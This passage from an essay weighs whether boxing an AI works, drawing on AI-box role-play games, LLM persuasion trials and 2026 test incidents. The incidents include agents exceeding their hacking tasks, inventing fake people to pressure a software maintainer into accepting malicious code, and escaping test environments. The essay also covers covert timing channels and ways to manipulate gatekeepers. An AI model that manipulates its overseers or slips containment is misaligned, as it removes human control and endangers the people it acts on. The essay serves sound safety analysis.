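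The AI had lost two minutes earlier under the terms that pinkgothic had announced at the start, but Tarwedge had not checked the clock. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a game continue while the gatekeeper keeps talking, so the win probably stands, though narrowly. Part of the log is a reconstruction from memory because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game. A third person reviewed the session and accepted the result. Her main concern was that the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers had built the AI, might have made the gatekeeper more trusting.

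A later gatekeeper, Datawitch, was just as confident as Tarwedge. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch recalls at first dismissing the challenge because losing seemed impossible. The AI player, Ra, got out after about four hours. The two lived together, played for no money, and kept the conversation secret.

Most of the published transcripts come from games that the AI lost, and some show very little persuasion. In *ai box log*, the AI player, MileyCyrus, announced before starting that they were not playing to win or lose. The AI offered the gatekeeper, Dorikka, next week's lottery numbers. Dorikka refused them at first, accepted them in a second version of the story, and then turned down a cure for cancer as too complicated to check. MileyCyrus protested that an oracle is worthless if nobody trusts its answers, which is a fair complaint but doesn't give the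 gatekeeper a reason to release the AI.

Another AI player lost with a script designed to be "as awfully disgusting as possible". According to *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, the player told the gatekeeper that the unpleasantness would stop only when they typed the words that would release the AI. Even a win would have been little evidence about whether a real AI can be boxed, because the gatekeeper was a volunteer who could end the unpleasantness without harming anyone.

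### Counting the wins

If the reports are true, Yudkowsky's win against Russell in March 2002 refuted the claim that nobody could be talked into opening the box. He wanted only to refute that claim, so he needed no other wins.

Estimating how often an AI player wins is much harder. Yudkowsky won three of his five games, a success rate of 60 per cent, but with so few games the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 95 per cent. If his true rate were 15 per cent, he would win three or more games out of five about 3 per cent of the time, and if it were 95 per cent, he would win three or fewer about 2 per cent of the time.

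The five games also can't show that money made the difference. Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large ones, as you would expect if gatekeepers try harder when thousands of dollars are at risk. But if his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would still have won both small-stakes games 30 per cent of the time.

This arithmetic is also valid only if the gatekeepers were a random sample of some population, but they were volunteers. After the first two games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing. That was a sensible way to refute their claim, but people who cannot imagine losing may be unusually easy to beat. People who want to spend two hours arguing with an imaginary AI are probably also more willing than most to take its arguments seriously.

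Some games also go unreported, since a gatekeeper who wins by saying no for two hours has little to write up. In the comments on Datawitch's post, one reader who had won as gatekeeper wondered how many others had never mentioned it, and another described an easy win from about 2015. Suppose the AI wins four of forty games, and players report all four wins but only six of the 36 losses. The AI will then appear to win 40 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

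Yudkowsky's protocol already contains a partial remedy: announcing each game in public before playing it. Datawitch and Ra skipped this step. If players had announced a hundred games in advance and the AI had won ten of them, the confidence interval for its win rate would be about 5 to 18 per cent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but some later writers have given them more weight. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites the games, says that others replicated the result, and suggests that developers should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. The advice seems sound even if the success rate is unknown, because a laboratory could not rely on gatekeepers if even one in ten would give way to a human.

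### Would a real gatekeeper give way?

In the game, nothing terrible happens if the gatekeeper opens the box. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, asked in July 2002 what the first two gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they had wanted to keep the AI in. He proposed that each gatekeeper first take part in a public conversation, where others could question them and suggest reasons to refuse. Readers could then judge how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and said he would suggest it next time.

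An interview would also give the gatekeeper a reputation to protect, which might make up for some of the missing danger, though not all of it. But the AI's offers are as imaginary as its threats. A real AI might be able to cure a gatekeeper's sick child, so realistic stakes would strengthen the case for release as well as the case against it.

A more damaging possibility is that the AI player won with an argument that no real AI could use. *AI-box experiment*, a page on a critical wiki, describes one such argument, in which the AI player tells the gatekeeper that a reported win will make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, so letting the AI out of a pretend box will make the real world safer. This would work even on a gatekeeper who had dropped out of character, provided they cared about those dangers, as people on Yudkowsky's mailing list often did. It would be useless to an AI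 in a real box, because releasing that AI would cause the disaster the gatekeeper wanted to prevent.

The ban on real-world considerations seems to rule out this argument, and Yudkowsky said he had obeyed the ban. But *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* suggests that he won with an argument like this, and reads the rules more loosely. The transcripts would settle the matter, but nobody outside the games can see them. On the forum thread where Arenamontanus raised the comparison with prisoners, another commenter asked why anyone should believe the games had happened. Arenamontanus, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity but still wanted somebody to run the experiment properly and publish it.

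Yudkowsky answered suspicions of cheating by saying that the gatekeeper has to announce the AI's release, so the AI player cannot fake a win without the gatekeeper's consent. He said that getting that consent "shows something in itself". But it would show that one person can persuade another to lie for a good cause, which is much easier to believe than the original claim.

There is some case for secrecy. Ra said that the conversation with Datawitch would probably have gone differently if they had expected other people to read it. The reactions to pinkgothic's log are a small test of Yudkowsky's own reason for secrecy. One reader said they would never have done what Tarwedge did if they had thought the AI might be unfriendly, which is almost exactly the response Yudkowsky had predicted. But the same reader found the log very convincing as evidence that someone would let a real AI out. Another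 reader still struggled to believe the result, but accepted that this game was real, which they had not accepted about the secret games. Pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would object to publication, but wrote to him and learned that he did not.

As a compromise, a trusted third person could read each secret log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe or appealed to the good publicity. Tuxedage's games came close to this, since outsiders read the logs of his win against SoundLogic and his loss to the anonymous gatekeeper.

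Many of the known gatekeepers came from one small community, whose members enjoy following an argument to a strange conclusion. A possible exception is a series of games, recalled by a commenter on Tuxedage's report, against people who probably came from outside that community. All of them let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought AI research was immoral and at some point refused to discuss it any further. The commenter called their own memory "extremely fallible", so this is very weak evidence, but the result would be interesting if someone could repeat it.

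Defenders of the games reply that the real situation favours the AI far more. In the games, a human played the AI, usually for two to five hours, and won only if the gatekeeper knowingly set it free. A superintelligence would be much more persuasive than a human, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes trials in which even current systems beat skilled humans. A superintelligence might also have months to persuade its gatekeeper. Datawitch imagined guarding a real one for eight hours every day.

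This reply is strong if the humans playing the AI won by persuasion that would also work on someone who believed the danger was real. It is much weaker if they won because the gatekeeper was curious, tired or had nothing to lose, since a superintelligence facing a frightened gatekeeper would not have those advantages. pinkgothic's log is some evidence for persuasion, because a real AI could make the same plea against cruelty. But Tarwedge knew that nobody was suffering in the box and that nobody outside it was in danger.

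Higher stakes would help separate these explanations. One reader of Datawitch's post offered to play the gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player with better than one chance in eleven of winning should expect to profit. The reader predicted that nobody would accept. If nobody did, that would count somewhat against the AI players, though Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found losing so painful that they might have turned down a profitable bet.

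Yudkowsky also suggested versions of the game with several gatekeepers, all of whom the AI would have to persuade, or with a judge who would decide whether the AI had smuggled out something dangerous. These would be closer to how a careful laboratory might guard an AI. He said he did not have time to run them himself.

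## What do today's AI systems add to the evidence?

In the AI-box games, a human had to play the AI. Researchers can now run trials with real AI systems, and since 2025 they have measured how well these systems persuade tens of thousands of people. Companies and government testers have also reported what capable systems did when a test gave them more freedom than anyone intended. Yudkowsky's argument depends on people being open to persuasion by text alone, while defenders of boxes assume that developers will actually build the box and that it will contain the AI.

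### Persuasion through text

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI against human persuaders. The study recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a live chat with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 AI model from Anthropic, without knowing which. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and the human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

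Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9 per cent of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent. These figures overstate both persuaders' influence, because people also choose wrong answers without any help. Quiz takers working alone got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong. Deceptive humans raised that to about 38 per cent and a deceptive Claude to about 45 per cent, so Claude increased errors roughly twice as much as the paid humans did.

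Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave only four points by the tenth. One likely reason is that people caught Claude lying. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they agreed with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. Human persuaders saw no such drop. If gatekeepers react the same way, a long conversation might work against an AI that lies, although a better liar might not get caught.

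Other comparisons with humans have given different results. When Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, it did not significantly beat the human persuaders overall, though it did when arguing for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found a negligible average difference between models and humans, 0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) But there were few studies to pool, and the results depended heavily on the model and the type of conversation. The 2026 trials in which AI systems beat skilled humans are a better guide to what current models can do.

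The largest trials are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points towards the view it argued for. In the first experiment, which used an earlier version, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

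The same experiments included a crude version of the search that Yudkowsky imagined in 1996, in which an AI tests its words on simulated keepers. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading AI wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added about 2.3 points for the open-source models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Tailoring the argument to the individual listener added less than half a point on average.

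So searching for the right words helps, but not by much yet. Choosing among twelve candidate replies is a much smaller search than testing arguments on a billion simulated gatekeepers, and the predictions were probably rough, so a far better search might help much more. Among the styles of argument, offering a lot of facts and evidence helped most. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A gatekeeper who couldn't check the AI's facts would be especially vulnerable to this kind of persuasion.

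The newest large trial tests a mild form of the gradual persuasion that Yudkowsky described in 1999. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and without telling the user. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

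Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on the policy, those would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers tried to create more openings for it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, the hidden-persuasion group rated theirs as slightly more biased and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them.

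This is some evidence against the slow, unnoticed approach, but the researchers had told the chatbot to mention basic income at most once in a relevant session, and only in passing. A gatekeeper who spends eight hours a day talking to a boxed AI about that AI would give it far more openings.

### Why a gatekeeper should be harder to persuade

Opening a box is an action, but the trials above measured only opinions and quiz answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to get 14,779 British adults to do something, such as sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with an AI chat about a neutral topic. The approaches that changed the most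 opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

None of the people in these trials had promised to refuse or had a rule to break. Signing a petition takes a minute, and people rarely regret it. The quiz takers had a mild warning, since they knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help. But they wanted the right answer, so they had a reason to listen. A gatekeeper would know that the AI was trying to get out and would have decided beforehand not to let it.

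Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to open the box is 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gatekeeper will open it only if that number passes 50. A conversation that raises it by 12 points, the average for the conversations with GPT-4o, would leave it at 17, and the box would stay shut. But the effect may be much larger for some people. In the quiz, some people went along with Claude 10 per cent of the time and others 100 per cent, though part of that spread must be chance. A laboratory whose staff took turns as gatekeeper would have to worry about the most persuadable of them.

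The petition results suggest that an AI could most easily persuade a gatekeeper who already half wants to let it out. Yudkowsky in 1999 would have been a terrible choice of gatekeeper because he was on the AI's side.

One attempt to persuade a real gatekeeper happened by accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well various models could hack when run as agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

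A maintainer is a kind of gatekeeper, with a duty to keep bad code out. This one was not being paid by a researcher to talk and had not agreed to take part in any experiment, so the case avoids one big weakness of the games, that their stakes are imaginary. It is still only one refusal. UK AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm, but it took little comfort from this, because in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that depended on people staying alert.

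### The sealed room that nobody builds

The agents could reach the maintainer because UK AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet. It did this, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because the agents needed to download tools and the testers wanted to know what a capable human attacker could achieve with the models. The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models, each trying to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. No agent tried to break out of the machine it was running on, though it had little need to with an internet connection.

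Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in UK AISI's hacking tests at the time. UK AISI explained that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires its testers to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

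This is a small example of MIRI's argument that a sealed AI is not much use. UK AISI exists to look for dangers in AI, and it was under less commercial pressure than any company. It still chose not to seal the test completely, because it would have learned less about what the models could do.

The agent may not have believed that it had access to the outside world. In the October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario with simulated people and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. An AI that wrongly thinks it is in a box may treat real people as part of a test. But that mistake cannot be the whole explanation, since the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.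 The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models.

Access is even more common in ordinary use than in tests. Businesses use AI agents to write software, search the web, handle files and send messages, and an agent cannot do most of this from a sealed computer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervising them. In those cases, the AI is neither isolated nor watched by a gatekeeper who reads every message.

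Models that are never released to the public are not necessarily in a box. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that the company was using heavily for its own coding and other agent work. Some people at the leading companies would like to keep all of their most powerful future models in-house. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That seems right, because an in-house model that writes the company's software has far more influence on the world than an AI that can only communicate through a text terminal.

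Both speakers in Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue assumed that the makers of a transhuman AI would at least try to seal it in. In practice, an AI doesn't need to persuade a gatekeeper to connect it to the internet if its developers did so from the start. This makes the old debate less relevant to what companies are doing, but it doesn't show that boxes fail, since hardly anyone has tried strict containment.

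### When the room is supposed to be sealed

Developers do sometimes try to isolate a model, and in 2026 several of these attempts failed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected them to the internet by mistake. "Broken out" is therefore a poor description of what happened. OpenAI's case was closer to a real escape, and Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating further cases.

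The most alarming report is also the vaguest. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These sources are anonymous, and "contain or control" is a broad phrase, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to control even if it never leaves its machine. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the models got past strong barriers or weak ones.

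Experts who spoke to Axios blamed the summer's incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments. More careful engineers might avoid such weaknesses, and verified isolation software might rule out some of them. But the organisations involved were among the most experienced in the world and had strong reasons to be careful. Safety depends on the boxes that people build in ordinary working conditions, with deadlines and outside contractors, and the incidents are a reason to trust those boxes less.

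Anthropic's account also shows that a failure can go unnoticed for months. One of its four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious. A superintelligence that went unnoticed on the internet for seven months would have had plenty of time to make its escape permanent.

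In the reported cases, the models seem to have been trying to finish the hacking exercises that people had given them, and there is no sign that they wanted freedom for its own sake. In some of UK AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task, but agents also overstepped in runs without that error. This is not obviously safer than an AI that wants to escape, because an AI with no such wish could still leave its box to get something it needs for its task.

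### What happens to the five premises

Yudkowsky's premise about channels that the builders did not list has gained the most support of his five. The channels were much more ordinary than a circuit that turns itself into a radio. One was an accidental internet connection, which engineers already know to avoid.

The premise that humans are not secure has gained some support too. Current models can shift opinions, get signatures and mislead people paid for correct answers, and in at least some trials they do it better than humans. None of these trials tested whether a model could get a forewarned person to break a serious commitment. The role-played games, despite their faults, are still the closest thing to such a test.

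Today's systems give little support to the premise that one failure is enough. People survived the failures of 2026 and learned from them. UK AISI tightened its rules on internet access, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added safeguards. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because he had a far more capable AI in mind.

The trials provide little evidence about the other two premises, that gatekeepers cannot foresee the best arguments and that a great mind could learn a lot from a little data. No system in any of this evidence was a superintelligence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that training with ten times as much computing power was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, a model trained with a million times as much would gain only about ten points. But the largest models they tested were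 chatbots from early 2025, and the data don't show whether this pattern would hold for a mind that understands people better than they understand themselves.

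## Is an AI that only answers questions safer?

An oracle can only answer questions, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents could browse the web, run code and invent fake people. If an oracle recommends a new kind of reactor, people still have to read the design, decide it is sound and build it, and they can stop at any stage. An oracle should also be easier to switch off than an AI that runs factories, at least until people come to depend on its answers.

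In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful about a slightly different design.

### Tools and agents

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints part of his critique of Yudkowsky's institute. His model for an AI that only answers questions was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into taking the first.

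Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought most software could work either way. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

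He thought the boxed oracles other people discussed were agents with their own goals, which was why they had to be confined. He believed a tool would not need confinement because it would have no goals. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not deliberately deceive anyone. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why. He also hoped people could use a tool to test a set of goals before building an agent with them.

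This plan has a weakness, which several readers pointed out at the time. A tool and an agent share the difficult first step, so anyone who has a powerful tool is most of the way to building an agent. Developers now routinely turn tools into agents by connecting the model behind a chatbot to a web browser or a command line. Karnofsky had considered programmers who might unleash an agent to gain power. He replied that such people would ignore Yudkowsky's safety theories too, so they would have to be stopped with security measures. That is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's institute, but it means that a tool stays safe only if nobody who has it turns it into an agent.

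### Why answering takes a search

Yudkowsky had discussed a similar idea in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an essay that Karnofsky quotes. People kept telling him that an AI that only answered questions would not need any goals. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think, because nearly every possible answer to a hard question is wrong, and finding the right one requires choosing well what to learn and which methods to try. Telling someone the time feels like it involves no goal only because the speaker can read the answer off a watch instead of having to work it out.

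Karnofsky found this vague, and pointed out that ordinary software also searches for good answers without becoming an agent. He seems right that a powerful search isn't dangerous in itself. A chess program examines an enormous number of positions, but it searches only moves on the board, not ways to upset its opponent. An oracle is much more worrying if its search also covers how each possible answer would affect its reader.

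The 2008 essay also considers an AI whose goal is to have no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky objects that even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by the width of a neutron, and that tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. If every such effect counts as infinitely bad, every option is infinitely bad, and the AI has no way to choose between them. Programmers might manage to exempt trivial effects, but they would still have to allow the effects of the answers, which could be enormous. A cure for a disease, for example, could change millions of lives. Yudkowsky asks whether the AI would think about such consequences, and whether it would care about them as its questioner does. If not, the questioner would have to foresee them without its help.

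*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) examines how the tool displays its result. A map can show a route, but a complicated plan needs an explanation, and the program must have some rule for choosing which explanation to give. In an example borrowed from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. A program that chose its answers only to produce good outcomes might avoid this, but it would have a reason to tell the patient something false whenever that worked better than the truth.

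Either system could manipulate people without being programmed to, by choosing words for their predicted effect on the reader. One system in the British persuasion trials already chose words this way. A program that always prints its ten best options in the same format does not, and Karnofsky seems to have had something like that in mind. Researchers have since looked for ways to score an oracle without rewarding it for manipulating its readers.

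Even when an AI only lists options, having a human choose among them helps only as far as that human can tell good options from bad ones, which can be hard. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an oracle gives a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but humans cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They could test it in a laboratory, which is often a better check than an explanation, but they would have to make the protein before they knew what it did.

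Yudkowsky thought a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but that building one safely would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent. He also doubted that software naturally develops into tools that suggest actions and wait for approval, since most software acts without asking. A car's stability control, for example, applies the brakes on its own.

### From the Moon to a single bit

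Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue in which Alice keeps tightening the restrictions on an oracle and Bob keeps objecting. The second half is rough notes that leave out some of the reasoning.

Bob begins by asking how much safer an oracle would be than a genie, an AI that carries out instructions in the world. A genie that worked properly could protect humanity from other AIs, at least for a while. Bob calls a success on that scale a "pivotal achievement". He argues that if an oracle were only 0.01 per cent safer, the extra safety would not make up for its being less useful.

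Alice answers that she can make the oracle much safer by putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link to send answers to Earth. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the flow of electrons in the transistors, so the AI might be able to influence the waves. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. This is a good answer to the worry about improvised radios, because even if the AI could alter the signal very slightly, it would have no way to learn which of its actions had which effect.

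But a person still reads the answers, and Bob says the AI can manipulate that person. Alice responds that she won't tell the AI that humans exist. Bob replies that the AI may deduce a lot from its own code, which is plausible, since the code is a large sample of human work.

Alice next limits each answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the AI could also send information through the timing of its replies, which is one of Lampson's covert channels. If the AI can reply at any second within an hour, its choice of second can carry almost 12 bits, which may be more than the answer itself. Alice writes in her notes only that she will "time it", presumably by releasing every answer at a fixed moment.

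Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice wants to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI. The answer takes only one bit, but nobody can check it, so a hostile oracle could recommend the worse policy. Alice thinks the oracle would gain nothing from this because it couldn't coordinate with the AIs that came later. Bob says there is proof that it could. He probably means results showing that programs can cooperate without exchanging messages if they can read each other's code. An oracle that expected a future AI to help it in return would have a reason to steer people towards building that AI.

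In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The proof goes to a verifier, a program that checks every step. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys it. No human sees the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

It might work because the verifier leaves the AI almost nothing to choose. If the verifier has no flaws, the AI can't get a 1 for a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms, however clever or hostile it is. But it can still withhold a proof, so people learn very little from a 0. The theorem might be false, unprovable, too hard for the AI, or something the AI would rather they didn't know.

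Then Bob says that the system is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that Alice's machine could have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but thinks it would have advanced MIRI's own research by a week or a month, because researchers there hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work goes into thinking up theorems, and the box can only prove them.

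### Safe or useful

Yudkowsky concludes that when people work out in detail how a restricted AI would save the world, they often find that it isn't very safe or isn't very useful. The word "often" makes this hard to test. A stronger version would be that any limit strict enough to make a hostile superintelligence harmless also blocks everything that could make the world safe from other AIs. A single counterexample would refute the stronger version, but it would have to include a question, a limit on the answer and a believable plan for using the answer. Refuting the weaker version matters less in practice, because people who want a safe oracle need only one design that works.

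"Useful" can also mean two things here. Bob counts an oracle as useful only if it leads to a pivotal achievement, a standard very few inventions in history would meet. In the ordinary sense, an oracle is useful if people would pay for its answers. Bob has argued only that a safe oracle would not be useful in the first sense, but someone who hears that it is useless may think he means the second.

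Nobody has put a hostile superintelligence behind a verifier, so the safety half of the dilemma is still untested. There is now some evidence on the usefulness half, including the result Alice chose as her example.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked by machine

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

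The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker took less than 28 minutes.

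This is very close to Alice's verifier. Humans fixed the theorem in advance, an AI supplied most or all of a proof too long for anyone to read through, and machines checked it in a way that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. Lean's logic is not quite the set theory Alice had in mind, but it serves the same purpose. The timeline on Lean's website lists other work of this kind, including Google DeepMind's AI proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, announced in May, and a sandboxed program for judging proofs, launched in June.

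The verifier needs more care than it gets in the dialogue. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how people found many more bugs in Lean's own checker and competing checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he built a checker called con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. It was one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof.

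Alice's thermite would still be useful if the verifier had a bug, because a hostile AI might trick the verifier into printing a 1 but could get nothing else out. The real proof had far more ways to affect the world. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers, and compiling Lean code can run programs hidden inside it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code couldn't interfere with them. That protects the result of the checks, but not a computer that has already compiled the original. Nobody has reported anything malicious in this proof, and the people checking it were trying to find out whether it was correct, not to contain Claude.

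### What one bit would have been worth

Suppose Alpöge had burned the proof and published only the 1. Mathematicians would still have gained something, because they had spent decades proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and one trustworthy bit would remove the "if" from all of them. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on a generalised version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude also proved. Alice's box is therefore not useless by the ordinary standard.

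But most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many of them care more about why it is true, which the single bit cannot explain. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) called the news amazing but added that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and looked forward to learning about the proof as people came to understand it.

People are trying to read the proof, which is hard because Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Two days after the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. He describes it as a work in progress that still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses and on results taken from the Lean code (Rubinstein,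 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

All of this requires a much wider channel than Alice allowed. Even if each line of the Lean code carried only one bit, the code would carry about four times as much information as the first frame in *That Alien Message*. The discovery also depended on conversation. In the announcement, which Fernando Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026) quotes at length, Alpöge describes working with Claude for months and guiding it to the right kind of problem before it far outpaced him. Nobody knows whether an AI in Alice's chamber, with no one to talk to, would have found the proof.

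The Riemann proof therefore shows that a safe oracle could produce something of value, but it doesn't refute Bob's argument. He had already accepted that the box could advance mathematics by decades, and knowing that the hypothesis is true does not protect anyone from a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He worries about the ability that produced the proof, which a narrower output channel would not reduce.

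Bob's argument is weaker where it relies on MIRI's experience. MIRI's researchers were trying to work out what a safe AI would be, so they seldom had an exact theorem to prove. Security engineers more often do. Breitner knew from the start that he wanted a checker that would never accept a false theorem, and people can state similar goals for an operating system or for the software that isolates one program from another. If a human writes the software and states the goal, an oracle behind a verifier could supply the proof without anyone having to read it. A collection of such proofs might make many computers much harder to attack. Bob would say that this only adds to a big pool, and he may be right, but it would contribute directly to safety.

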